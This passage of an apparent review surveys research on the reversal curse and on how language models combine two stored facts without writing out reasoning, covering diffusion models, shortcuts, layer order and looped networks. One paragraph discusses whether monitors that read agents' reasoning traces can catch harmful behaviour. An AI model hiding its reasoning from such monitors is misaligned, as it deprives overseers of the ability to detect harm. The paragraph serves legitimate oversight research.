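Nie and colleagues overstate their result when they write that LLaDA "effectively breaks" the reversal curse. LLaDA's scores on the next line and the previous line are close mainly because it did badly on the next line, and it beat Qwen2.5 on the previous line by only 4 points. The models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

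*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, by Moongyu Jeon, Sangwoo Shin and colleagues (2026), has a better comparison. The researchers finetuned five models on real parent-child pairs, always in one direction. LLaDA and another diffusion model, Dream, then answered 44–54% of the reversed questions correctly, while three autoregressive models answered between 0.5% and 16% correctly. The pretraining data for all five may have included some of these families, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

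### From "[blank] is B" to "B is [blank]"

Masked training on "A is B" includes predicting A in "[blank] is B". The reverse question, "B is [blank]", requires the same answer from the same clue, but the model has never been trained with the blank after B. Jeon and colleagues point out that the objective alone doesn't explain why training on one form should help with the other.

Their explanation is that both forms use the same stored weight. In a one-layer transformer, the score of answer A for a blank at position i is a sum over the tokens in the sentence. Token B at position j contributes

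α(i, j) × Y[A, B].

Y[A, B] measures how strongly B supports the answer A, regardless of B's position. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much B contributes to the prediction at the blank. In most current transformers, positional information enters only through attention, so moving B to the other side of the blank changes α but not Y.

In the earlier example, four names each have a probability of 25%. If half of the blank's attention goes to Bob, one update on "[blank] is Bob", with the answer Alice and a learning rate of 1, sets Y[Alice, Bob] to 0.375 and Bob's entries for the other names to −0.125. If the model then gets "Bob is [blank]" and the same share of attention goes to Bob, these entries raise the probability of Alice to 30%, whereas next-token training on "Alice, then Bob" left it at 25%.

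The blank must also attend to Bob when he is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated if the network uses rotary encoding, the most common way of representing word positions. The proof needs a statistical assumption that real models may not satisfy. The correlation is perfect with ALiBi, an alternative that only adds a fixed amount to the score for each distance.

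The test used one-layer models and strings such as "d0D", in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. The models then had to supply the lowercase letter when it came after the capital. The table shows the results for strings of ten characters.

| Objective | How the network represents position | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Standard GPT-2 design | 99.8% | 0.0% |
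| Hidden tokens | Added to each token's representation | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Hidden tokens | Rotary encoding | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Hidden tokens | ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With the same data and objective, changing how the network represents position raised reverse accuracy from 12% to almost 100%. The objective is therefore only part of the explanation, at least in models this small.

A model could get a perfect score on this task by ignoring word order, but that would cause serious errors in ordinary text, where many relations can't be reversed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations can be reversed. Kitouni and colleagues had tested for this error with chains of three entities, where swapping two of them gives a wrong answer, and their model with a variable rate never made the mistake.

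### Diffusion models that still fail

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found much worse results in some cases. They first trained LLaDA on statements in one direction, such as "A's parent is B", and then on questions and answers in the same direction. The table shows how LLaDA did on four questions about each fact.

| Question gives | Parents and children | Correct | Companies and CEOs | Correct |
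|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as in training | Who is A's parent? | 92.0% | Who is A's CEO? | 83.7% |
| A, reworded | Whose child is A? | 24.5% | Whose company is A? | 77.8% |
| B | Whose parent is B? | 24.9% | What is B CEO of? | 0.4% |
| B | Who is B's child? | 46.7% | What is B's company? | 0.3% |

The results for questions about parents and children are hard to interpret, because rewording the question in the trained direction lowered the score as much as reversing it. The results for companies look like the original reversal curse, with high scores in one direction, however the question was worded, and scores near zero in the other.

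He et al. attribute the errors to one-sided training data, poor handling of inverse relations and the model's treatment of names as separate pieces, which they say accounts for 27% of the errors. For example, the model wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn". The question-and-answer stage probably contributed too. It made 50 passes over the data, compared with 3 in the first stage, and hid only the answers, so the model practised producing B but never A.

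The paper's remedy always hides whole names. It also adds 200 exercises of the form "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [blank]" and reversed versions of 200 facts. Together, these changes raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and on "What is B's company?" from 0.3% to 2.9%. These gains are too small to confirm that the causes the remedy targets are the main ones, or to justify the abstract's claim that the method "effectively alleviates" the curse.

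By contrast, a diffusion model in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* had no reversal problem. Its training text stated the relations in both directions for many other people, which may explain the difference. The first-stage text used by He and colleagues contained only one direction.

### Which words the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated which hidden words help models avoid the reversal curse. On four benchmarks, they compared BERT-style masked training with a method that Xu Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025. That method puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence, as in "[blank] is B. A is B", and trains an autoregressive model to predict the complete one token by token. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, and the researchers tested the missing direction of the rest.

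| Benchmark | Masked training | Copy with gaps | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities and 20 relations, one token each | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Plain next-token prediction scored close to 0%. Both methods also did better than that on the fourth benchmark, Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy of nonsense categories, but the researchers could not define a proper test there without hiding A. The first two columns do not compare the objectives fairly, because on the two language benchmarks the researchers used BERT (340 million parameters) for masked training and Gemma 3 (4 billion) for the copies with gaps.

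Training on copies with gaps changes only the format of the text, and the model still learns by next-token prediction. But B now comes before the A that the model has to predict, so this method is closer to training on reversed text than to the identity bridge.

Hiding A was necessary, as the last column shows, but not always sufficient. On the simplest benchmark, hiding A some of the time was enough for the autoregressive model to have some success. BERT-style training worked reliably only when the program sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B.

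In another test, the researchers hid A and the relation but never B. The model had seen B in every training example, but it scored 0% on the forward question because it had only used B as a clue and had not learned to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that developers often train chatbots only on the answers in a conversation, not on the users' questions, so the models may have trouble recalling facts from the questions. Mayne had suspected the same effect in the original GPT-3 experiment.

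### One fact or two?

Masked training seems to give a model two separate records of a fact, one for each direction. In Jeon and colleagues' theory, the model uses the same weight, Y[A, B], to predict A from B in both "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]", but it uses a different weight, Y[B, A], to predict B from A. Training sets both weights because it sometimes masks A and sometimes masks B. This fits Nanda's picture of a one-way lookup table with a second entry for the reverse.

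Results from a classifier that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained to recognise reversals also suggest that the models store a fact and its reverse separately. The classifier could not distinguish reverses from unrelated facts in the autoregressive model, and mainly confused them with other facts about the same entity in the BERT-style model.

Editing experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced how LLaDA and Dream look up facts. The first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever name is visible, and the next few layers use it to retrieve the other name. The lookup therefore starts from a different internal state in each direction. When they changed a stored fact with methods developed for autoregressive models, answers to reverse questions stayed the same. A method that writes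 a separate entry for each direction raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

One can still argue that a model knows a fact if it answers correctly in both directions, however it stores the answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that this view is reasonable, and one of their tests supports it. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, their models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than an association between the two words.

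A model can answer questions as well with two records of a fact as with one, as long as the fact doesn't change. But if a developer corrects the name of Alice's husband from Bob to Dan in the forward direction only, the model may still name Alice as Bob's wife.

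## How reliable are measurements of the compositionality gap?

The compositionality gap is harder to measure than the reversal curse. A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. It can also answer incorrectly because researchers taught it the facts in an unusual way, which makes the gap look larger. Published figures range from about 15% to 100%, depending on the model and the questions.

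### The first report

Ofir Press and colleagues named the gap in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press's team asked the GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge that each required two facts to answer. Larger models improved faster on single-hop questions than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink with size.

The compositionality gap can stay the same even as models improve. Suppose a small model answers both sub-questions correctly for 20 of 100 two-step questions, and answers the full question correctly for 12 of those 20. A larger model answers both sub-questions correctly for 60, and the full question for 36 of those 60. The larger model answers three times as many full questions correctly, but both models have a gap of 40%.

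Larger models do better on most tests, so when the compositionality gap did not shrink with size, it looked like a lasting limit. Papers from 2026, such as *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* by Venuto and Venuto, still cite this result as evidence that scale alone does not close the gap. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap narrows with size in newer model families.

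### Signs of each hop inside the network

One possible explanation is that larger models improve at only one of the two hops. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop inside three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To test the first hop, the researchers converted the network's internal state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token probabilities and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then repeated the measurement with the song changed to "Thriller" or the relation changed to "a plagiarist of". If the network identifies the singer, the name should be more probable with the original wording.

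They tested the second hop by slightly altering the internal state in the direction that made Wonder's name more probable. If the network uses the singer's identity to find the mother, its prediction should move closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each sign appeared at the layer where it was most frequent.

| Sign | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
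| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Signs of the first hop became more frequent as model size increased, but signs of the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the gap reported by Press and colleagues did not shrink. A larger model would be better at identifying Stevie Wonder but no better at using that answer to identify his mother.

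But the measurements are indirect. The second-hop test counts any shift in the right direction, even a tiny one, and a model can pass it without knowing the mother's name. In the 7B model, the first-hop sign appeared most often in the last layer, where no later layer could use it. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some latent reasoning because they examined one layer at a time and only the first token of each name.

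The results also differ widely between types of question, which the averages do not show. When a prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop sign appeared in 82–89% of cases at every model size. The obstacle to the second hop in other questions therefore does not affect every kind of fact.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Another study by Yang and colleagues, on shortcuts, begins with a prompt that asks for the country where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the right answer, the United States, by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Olympics that year. But it could also answer correctly without recalling either fact, because Johansson is American and many texts mention her together with the United States. The United States is also a good guess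 for any question that asks for a country.

To exclude the first shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions whose answer can be guessed from the first entity's name, such as which country the University of Washington is in. The remaining 7,232 questions form a test set called SOCRATES.

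The researchers checked for guessing by removing part of the question. If a model still named the right country when the prompt said "the person" instead of "Scarlett Johansson", they discarded its correct answer to the full question. They also discarded correct answers when a model wrote "1984" before the country or listed several possible answers. These rules remove only correct answers, so they cannot raise a model's score.

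The researchers then tested 41 models. The table shows how often two of the best models combined facts they knew when they had to answer immediately. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the gap.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. If country and year questions had equal weight, GPT-4o would score 45% instead of 7.6%. The filter causes this imbalance, because people and universities often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries. A single percentage for the gap therefore means little without a breakdown by type of bridge entity.

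The country score is based on few questions, but it held up when the researchers used Google to extend the search for shared documents to the whole web. They speculate that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in pretraining data. GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the whole test set when it could write a reasoning trace, so the year questions were not too hard in themselves.

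Shortcuts can raise scores substantially. Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards. Yang and colleagues also examined the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them (7,415 of 8,693), the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%.

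One shared document is weak evidence that a model learned the answer directly, so the 85% figure indicates only a risk of shortcuts. Shortcuts can't explain the gap Press and colleagues found, because a shortcut produces a correct answer and so hides a failure. If GPT-3 used shortcuts, its real gap was larger than the published one.

Larger models still did slightly better once the shortcuts were gone. On questions where both models knew the two facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. With reasoning traces, larger models gained much more.

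The best evidence that models can combine facts without shortcuts comes from OLMo 7B, because its developers published its training texts in order. Yang and colleagues tested 557 versions of the model saved during pretraining. They found 110 questions for which it knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of the 110 correctly at some stage, although the first and last entities had never appeared together in a training sequence. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before it began answering the combined question. This is a low success rate from a small model, but it shows that ordinary pretraining can produce the ability.

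Besides filtering the questions, another safeguard is to look inside the network. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined correct answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite appeared in the middle of the network before the translation did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. The model may have learned to go directly from film to year, or it may have represented the director in a form that their method could not read.

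### Teaching models invented facts

Searching public text collections can't prove that two entities never appeared together in a commercial model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *The Two-Hop Curse* by using invented facts, as they had in the original reversal experiments with Berglund and colleagues.

They made up 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. The researchers used everyday words as names so that each would be a single token. They trained models on questions and answers about the triplets, divided as follows.

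| Triplets | Single facts | Two-hop questions with a reasoning trace | Two-hop questions answered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 undemonstrated | Training | Test | Test |

The demonstrated triplets gave the models practice at combining facts, and the other triplets tested whether they could combine new ones. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the training set had 68,580 items. The two facts of a triplet never appeared in the same document.

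Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts well. They also answered the new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could examine probabilities only for Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, both models rated the right city about as unlikely as a city taken from another test question, so there was no partial success that the accuracy scores failed to capture.

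Results were less extreme with real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested nine leading models on questions compiled by Biran and colleagues, counting only those for which a model knew both facts. In more than half of the question categories, the models never answered correctly without writing out their reasoning, while in others they often did. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. They had removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, but had not checked for documents that mention both the first entity and the answer.

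### Two attempts to repair the failure

Balesni and colleagues then tried to make latent reasoning work by controlling which layers learned which facts. To go from Russ to Hay to Showing, the network must store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. They forced this order on Llama 3 8B by training layers 0–12 on the facts about spouses and layers 12–24 on the facts about birth cities. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions and went through all the stages twice, but accuracy did not improve.

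Layer order was probably not the only obstacle. If training places facts in random layers, about half of the pairs should end up in the right order by luck. If order were the only obstacle, the models would have answered about half of the questions correctly, but they had done no better than chance.

The second attempt added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity internally. The researchers applied it at layer 10 of 32, to the last token of descriptions such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded an internal state from which the network could predict the name Hay, and the other rewarded a state that resembled the network's input representation of that name.

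The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and accuracy again stayed at chance. Because the network never formed a good representation of the bridge entity for the test questions, the experiment leaves open whether one would have been enough. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their added term covered only the first hop and did nothing to make the network use Hay's name for a second lookup.

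### Where models do combine new facts

The same researchers found three conditions in which models answered two-hop questions directly. In the first, each training document contained both facts of a triplet, with the spouse before the birth city, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered some of the questions that had not been demonstrated.

This success may itself come from a shortcut, because Russ and Showing now appear in the same document and the model can learn to connect them directly, as Balesni and colleagues note. When the researchers placed facts about other triplets between the two, accuracy fell, reaching chance with ten other triplets. The right city was still somewhat more probable than a random one, but a model that had merely linked Russ with every city in his document would show the same pattern.

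The second condition used no finetuning and put both facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other triplets. Llama again answered some questions correctly. As with reversal, using facts in the prompt is a different skill from using stored ones.

The third condition is the most informative. The models learned an invented fact about a fictional person and had to combine it with a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model learned which bridge a woman named Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at, and then had to name the city she works in. No training text could have linked her with the city. Across 18 sets of such questions, average accuracy was about 20%, with large differences between types of entity. A model could get some of these right by naming a common city or year. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right answer with that of answers to other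 questions in the same set, and in many of the sets the right answer was more probable.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated this test with Llama 3 8B and got a similar score of 17%. To measure how often the model knew the second fact, Shi named the real bridge and asked for its city, and the model was right 67% of the time. A model that combined facts perfectly would therefore score about 67%, and Llama achieved roughly a quarter of that. The original 20% score reflects ignorance of the facts as well as failures to combine them, so it exaggerates the gap.

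The extra training terms from the earlier repair attempt barely helped in Shi's test, with scores of 16–22%. A different term, which makes the model's internal state at the end of the description match its state on reading the entity's name, raised accuracy to 49%. Shi trained the model only on single facts, with no two-hop questions, so much of the original failure came from how ordinary finetuning had stored the new fact.

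The contrast with the fully invented triplets suggests a false failure. In that experiment, a bridge entity such as Hay appeared in only two facts, always in the same two roles. A real bridge or country appears in thousands of pretraining texts, in many roles and alongside many other facts. Balesni and colleagues had listed this as a limitation, since earlier work with small models suggested that a network learns to combine facts about an entity only after training on enough combined questions that involve it. In their third condition, both the bridge entity and the second fact came from pretraining, so we can't tell from it which of the two made the difference.

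### From a curse to "lessons"

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, described a "complete failure to compose separately learned facts". It called this the two-hop curse and suggested that it might be a fundamental limitation of language models, like the reversal curse. The abstract drew the sweeping conclusion that models lack a general ability to combine facts without a reasoning trace.

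A notice later added to the paper warned that new research had produced contradictory evidence and asked readers to wait for a revision before citing it. The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, still reports chance accuracy when both facts are invented and come from separate documents. But it adds the successes with one invented and one real fact, and no longer treats the failure as general.

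Balesni and colleagues now warn against both underestimating and overestimating models' ability to combine facts internally. Seen alone, the experiment with invented triplets might suggest that models can't do this at all, while good scores on real questions might lead someone to overlook that the skill depends on facts having appeared together in pretraining.

The change also affected the paper's conclusions about AI safety. The first version argued that if models can't reason internally, people can oversee AI agents more easily by reading their reasoning traces, because the agents would have to write their plans down. The revised version recommends testing this kind of oversight directly, by giving agents realistic tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads their traces catches harmful behaviour.

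## Why do models fail to combine two facts they know?

The leading explanation is that a transformer can use a stored fact only at certain depths. A signal passes through the layers once, from bottom to top, and each layer has its own weights. In the question about the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", the lower layers have to identify John Lennon before the upper layers can look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. If training has stored the fact about Ono only in a lower layer, the signal has already passed that layer by the time Lennon is identified. A direct question about Lennon's spouse avoids this problem because the input already contains his name.

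### Following a question through the layers

Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence in six pretrained models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database, and excluded likely shortcuts. To find out what the model had computed by the word "Imagine", they copied its internal state at that word into another prompt, written to make the model describe whatever the state represented. If the model described John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity. They searched for Yoko Ono the same way at the end of the question.

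The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared. The wrong answers are all to questions for which the model knew both facts.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, right / wrong answers | Final answer, right / wrong answers | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 39–47% |
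| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 62–63% |

On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model. In four of the six, it appeared later when the model failed, as the explanation predicts, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

The last column comes from a test called back-patching. The researchers took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. The earlier layers could then work on a state that already contained the bridge entity. This produced the right answer to as many as 66% of the failed questions.

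That figure is an upper bound because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The missing second fact also can't explain every failure. In 33–65% of the failed questions, the right answer appeared inside the network, but the model gave a different one.

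Shi tested the timing more directly by inserting a model's representation of the bridge entity into the second-hop question, one layer at a time. Inserting it at an early layer (2–10 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B) raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% for questions that named the entity. Inserting it at a late layer did not help.

Longer questions fit this explanation less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on questions with up to four hops. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer first appeared around layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity at around layer 6. The paper found no such reversal in two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. An early answer may be just a good guess from the wording. Still,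 models seem to have other ways to reach an answer, as Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions about film directors also suggested.

### An invented world of 40,000 facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about an invented world, so that they could control which combinations of facts it had seen. The world had 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, and each entity was the subject of 20 facts, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts.

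The training set contained all the atomic facts and, in one typical run, about 273,600 two-hop facts. The researchers built the two-hop facts from only 95% of the atomic facts, called *exposed* facts, which therefore appeared in training both alone and in combinations. The other 5%, called *unexposed* facts, appeared only alone.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of the training set but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of exposed facts. The researchers continued training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these combinations rose to almost 100%. This kind of improvement, long after a model has memorised its training data, is called grokking. Accuracy on combinations of unexposed facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

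Wang and colleagues then traced which internal states affected the answer. Early in training, the state containing the bridge entity had little influence, so the model had probably memorised the two-hop answers one by one. After grokking, the layers up to the fifth retrieved the bridge entity, and the layers above used it to retrieve the second fact. The lower layers also retrieved the right bridge entity for unexposed facts, but the second fact was not stored in the upper layers.

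The researchers explain the change by comparing how much each method has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, while combining facts in two steps takes at most 80,000 entries, with one copy of each atomic fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking happen sooner. But no training example requires a second copy of an unexposed fact in the upper layers, so training does not push the model to store one there.

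The best support for this account comes from a different task, in which Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. This also requires two facts, but the network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and then compare them. The model did learn to use unexposed facts in this task. The failure therefore affects lookups that have to happen one after the other, not every task that needs two facts.

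### Which of the two facts must be exposed?

Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were exposed or neither was. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the two cases in which only one fact was exposed. Zhang and colleagues used all four cases to study the cause of the failure, training an eight-layer transformer for 3.5 million steps on a dataset like Wang and colleagues'.

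| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 100% |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Over 80% |
| Exposed | Unexposed | About 0% |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | About 0% |

The model succeeded in exactly the cases where the second hop was exposed. The layer-order explanation predicts this, because the lower layers learn every atomic fact and can use any of them for the first hop.

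To combine a fact with another, a model must also have seen it in the right position in training questions. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question but kept them as first hops. The model then failed whenever a test question needed one of those facts as its second hop.

Late in training, the network began to succeed on questions with an unexposed first hop. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's state for the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop question with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. Suppose the question asks who employs Alice's husband, who is Bob. The replacement might come from "Carol's brother is Bob". If the network represents Bob the same way wherever he comes up, it should still find his employer.

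Early in training, the swap usually made the model fail. The swap began to work with states from exposed facts at about the time the model learned to combine exposed facts, and with states from unexposed facts when the model learned to handle unexposed first hops. So the upper layers can continue from an unexposed first hop once the network's representation of Bob no longer depends on how it was produced.

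A model can fail to combine two facts even when researchers can read Bob's name from the network. Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from most unexposed facts while their model still couldn't use those facts in a two-hop question.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Training on "Bob's employer is Acme" does not teach the upper layers that fact. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this is because the lower layers already find "Acme", so the upper layers only have to turn it into output. But in a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Bob and the relation "employer", and have to find Acme.

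They tested this by looking for a single fixed matrix that, when multiplied by the state at layer 5, gives the final state. For single facts, this worked almost perfectly, as it should if the answer is already present at layer 5 and only needs converting. For two-hop questions, the fit was much worse.

The researchers got more convincing evidence by blocking attention in some layers, since a good fit does not prove that the upper layers do nothing else. For single facts, they prevented the relation's position from attending to the entity. Doing this in the lower layers reduced accuracy sharply, but doing it in layers 6–8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention to the position that holds the bridge entity. This made almost no difference in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6–8.

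Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on single facts teaches the upper layers "mapping" rather than "reasoning". These layers have been trained to output "Acme" when they are given Acme, but never to find Acme, Bob's employer, when they are given Bob.

### Storing each fact twice

If each hop needs its own copy of a fact, a model that answers two-hop questions directly should need about twice as much storage. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this with invented people and 17 relations between them. Naming one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so storing R relations for everyone takes about N × R × log₂ N bits. For 10,000 people and 17 relations, three possible methods require the following amounts of storage.

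| How the model answers | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 2.3 million |
| Two copies, one for each hop | 4.5 million |
| A separate memory of every two-hop answer | 38 million |

Earlier research had found that a well-trained transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. Assuming the same limit, they found that storing two copies of the facts explained the results far better than the other methods did. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, one copy seemed to be enough.

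This evidence is indirect. The models stored only 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the fit for two-hop questions was rough. The researchers also failed to find the bridge entity inside models that otherwise behaved as if they combined facts in two steps.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' models, theirs failed if a fact had never appeared as a *first* hop in a two-hop training question, even when the second hop was exposed. The reason is unclear, but the models that failed were much smaller and often close to their storage limit, which may have left little room for the shared representations that develop late in training.

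### Retraining the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design two remedies. In one, they further trained the upper layers of the fully trained transformer on the unexposed facts. They fed layer 6 the internal states that the network forms for Bob and "employer" when it answers two-hop questions, rather than starting from the words themselves, and trained the upper layers to output "Acme". They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities.

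Accuracy on both failing types of question rose substantially after only 7,750 more steps, although the model never saw an unexposed fact inside a two-hop training question. Balesni and colleagues tried to assign facts to particular layers, but their attempt may have failed because it did not give the upper layers the bridge entity in this form.

This result counts against a strong version of the architectural explanation, in which a transformer's fixed stack of layers makes the combination impossible. An ordinary transformer has room for the second copies and can use them, but it lacked training that would make its upper layers store those facts. But the remedy involves more than a change of data, since training text can't supply internal states directly to layer 6.

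### Using the same layers twice

The other remedy is a looped architecture, which sends the signal through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their network the same weights as the lower four, so that one copy of each fact could serve both hops.

They tried this with a GPT-style network and one based on the newer Llama design. They used about 16,000 real facts from Wikidata as well as the invented world. The table shows the looped networks' accuracy.

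| First hop / second hop | GPT, invented | Llama, invented | GPT, Wikidata | Llama, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed / exposed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Unexposed / exposed | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Exposed / unexposed | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Unexposed / unexposed | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

On questions with two unexposed facts, a looped network with four layers was right only about 10% of the time, and deeper ones did better.

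Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, showed that looping doesn't help merely by adding computation. They compared a four-layer block used twice with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation and has more weights. The looped network learned to combine unexposed facts, while the ordinary one stayed at zero accuracy however long they trained it.

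Looping does not let a network store more. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops, for models of up to 40 million parameters. The advantage of looping must therefore come from using the same stored facts again.

A different architecture removes much of the failure even when the data and the objective stay the same. Separate weights in each layer are part of the cause. Retraining the upper layers also helps, so the ordinary design seems to make the failure likely under normal training but not inevitable.

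However, sharing weights is not always enough. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with two groups of 500 entities, no facts connecting the groups, and two-hop training questions about only the first group. In the earlier experiments, an entity with an unexposed fact usually still appeared in two-hop questions through its other facts, but here no entity in the second group had served as a bridge during training. A looped network scored 71.1% on new questions about the first group and only 8.3% on questions about the second. The training set also had fewer two-hop questions for each exposed fact (two, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' experiment), which may have lowered both scores.

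After the first pass, this network gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 100%, even in the group where it then failed. But its internal state for that entity was quite different from the vector that represents the entity when its name appears in the input. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state about half and half with that vector before the second pass, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both groups without further training. They then built a network that does this mixing itself.

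The mismatch resembles the one between input and output representations that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse. Shi found a similar mismatch in ordinary pretrained models. After finetuning, the models could repeat a new fact, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, but their internal state at "the country she is a citizen of" was usually still closer to the old country's representation than to the new one's. When Shi replaced that state with the model's own representation of the new country, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. The second fact came from pretraining and was available to the upper layers, so where the network stored it was not the main obstacle here.

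Looped networks also have trouble with facts they learn later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took looped networks that could already combine unexposed facts and finetuned them on 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but failed to complete the lookup. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that included the new facts.

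## Which training data lets models combine facts?

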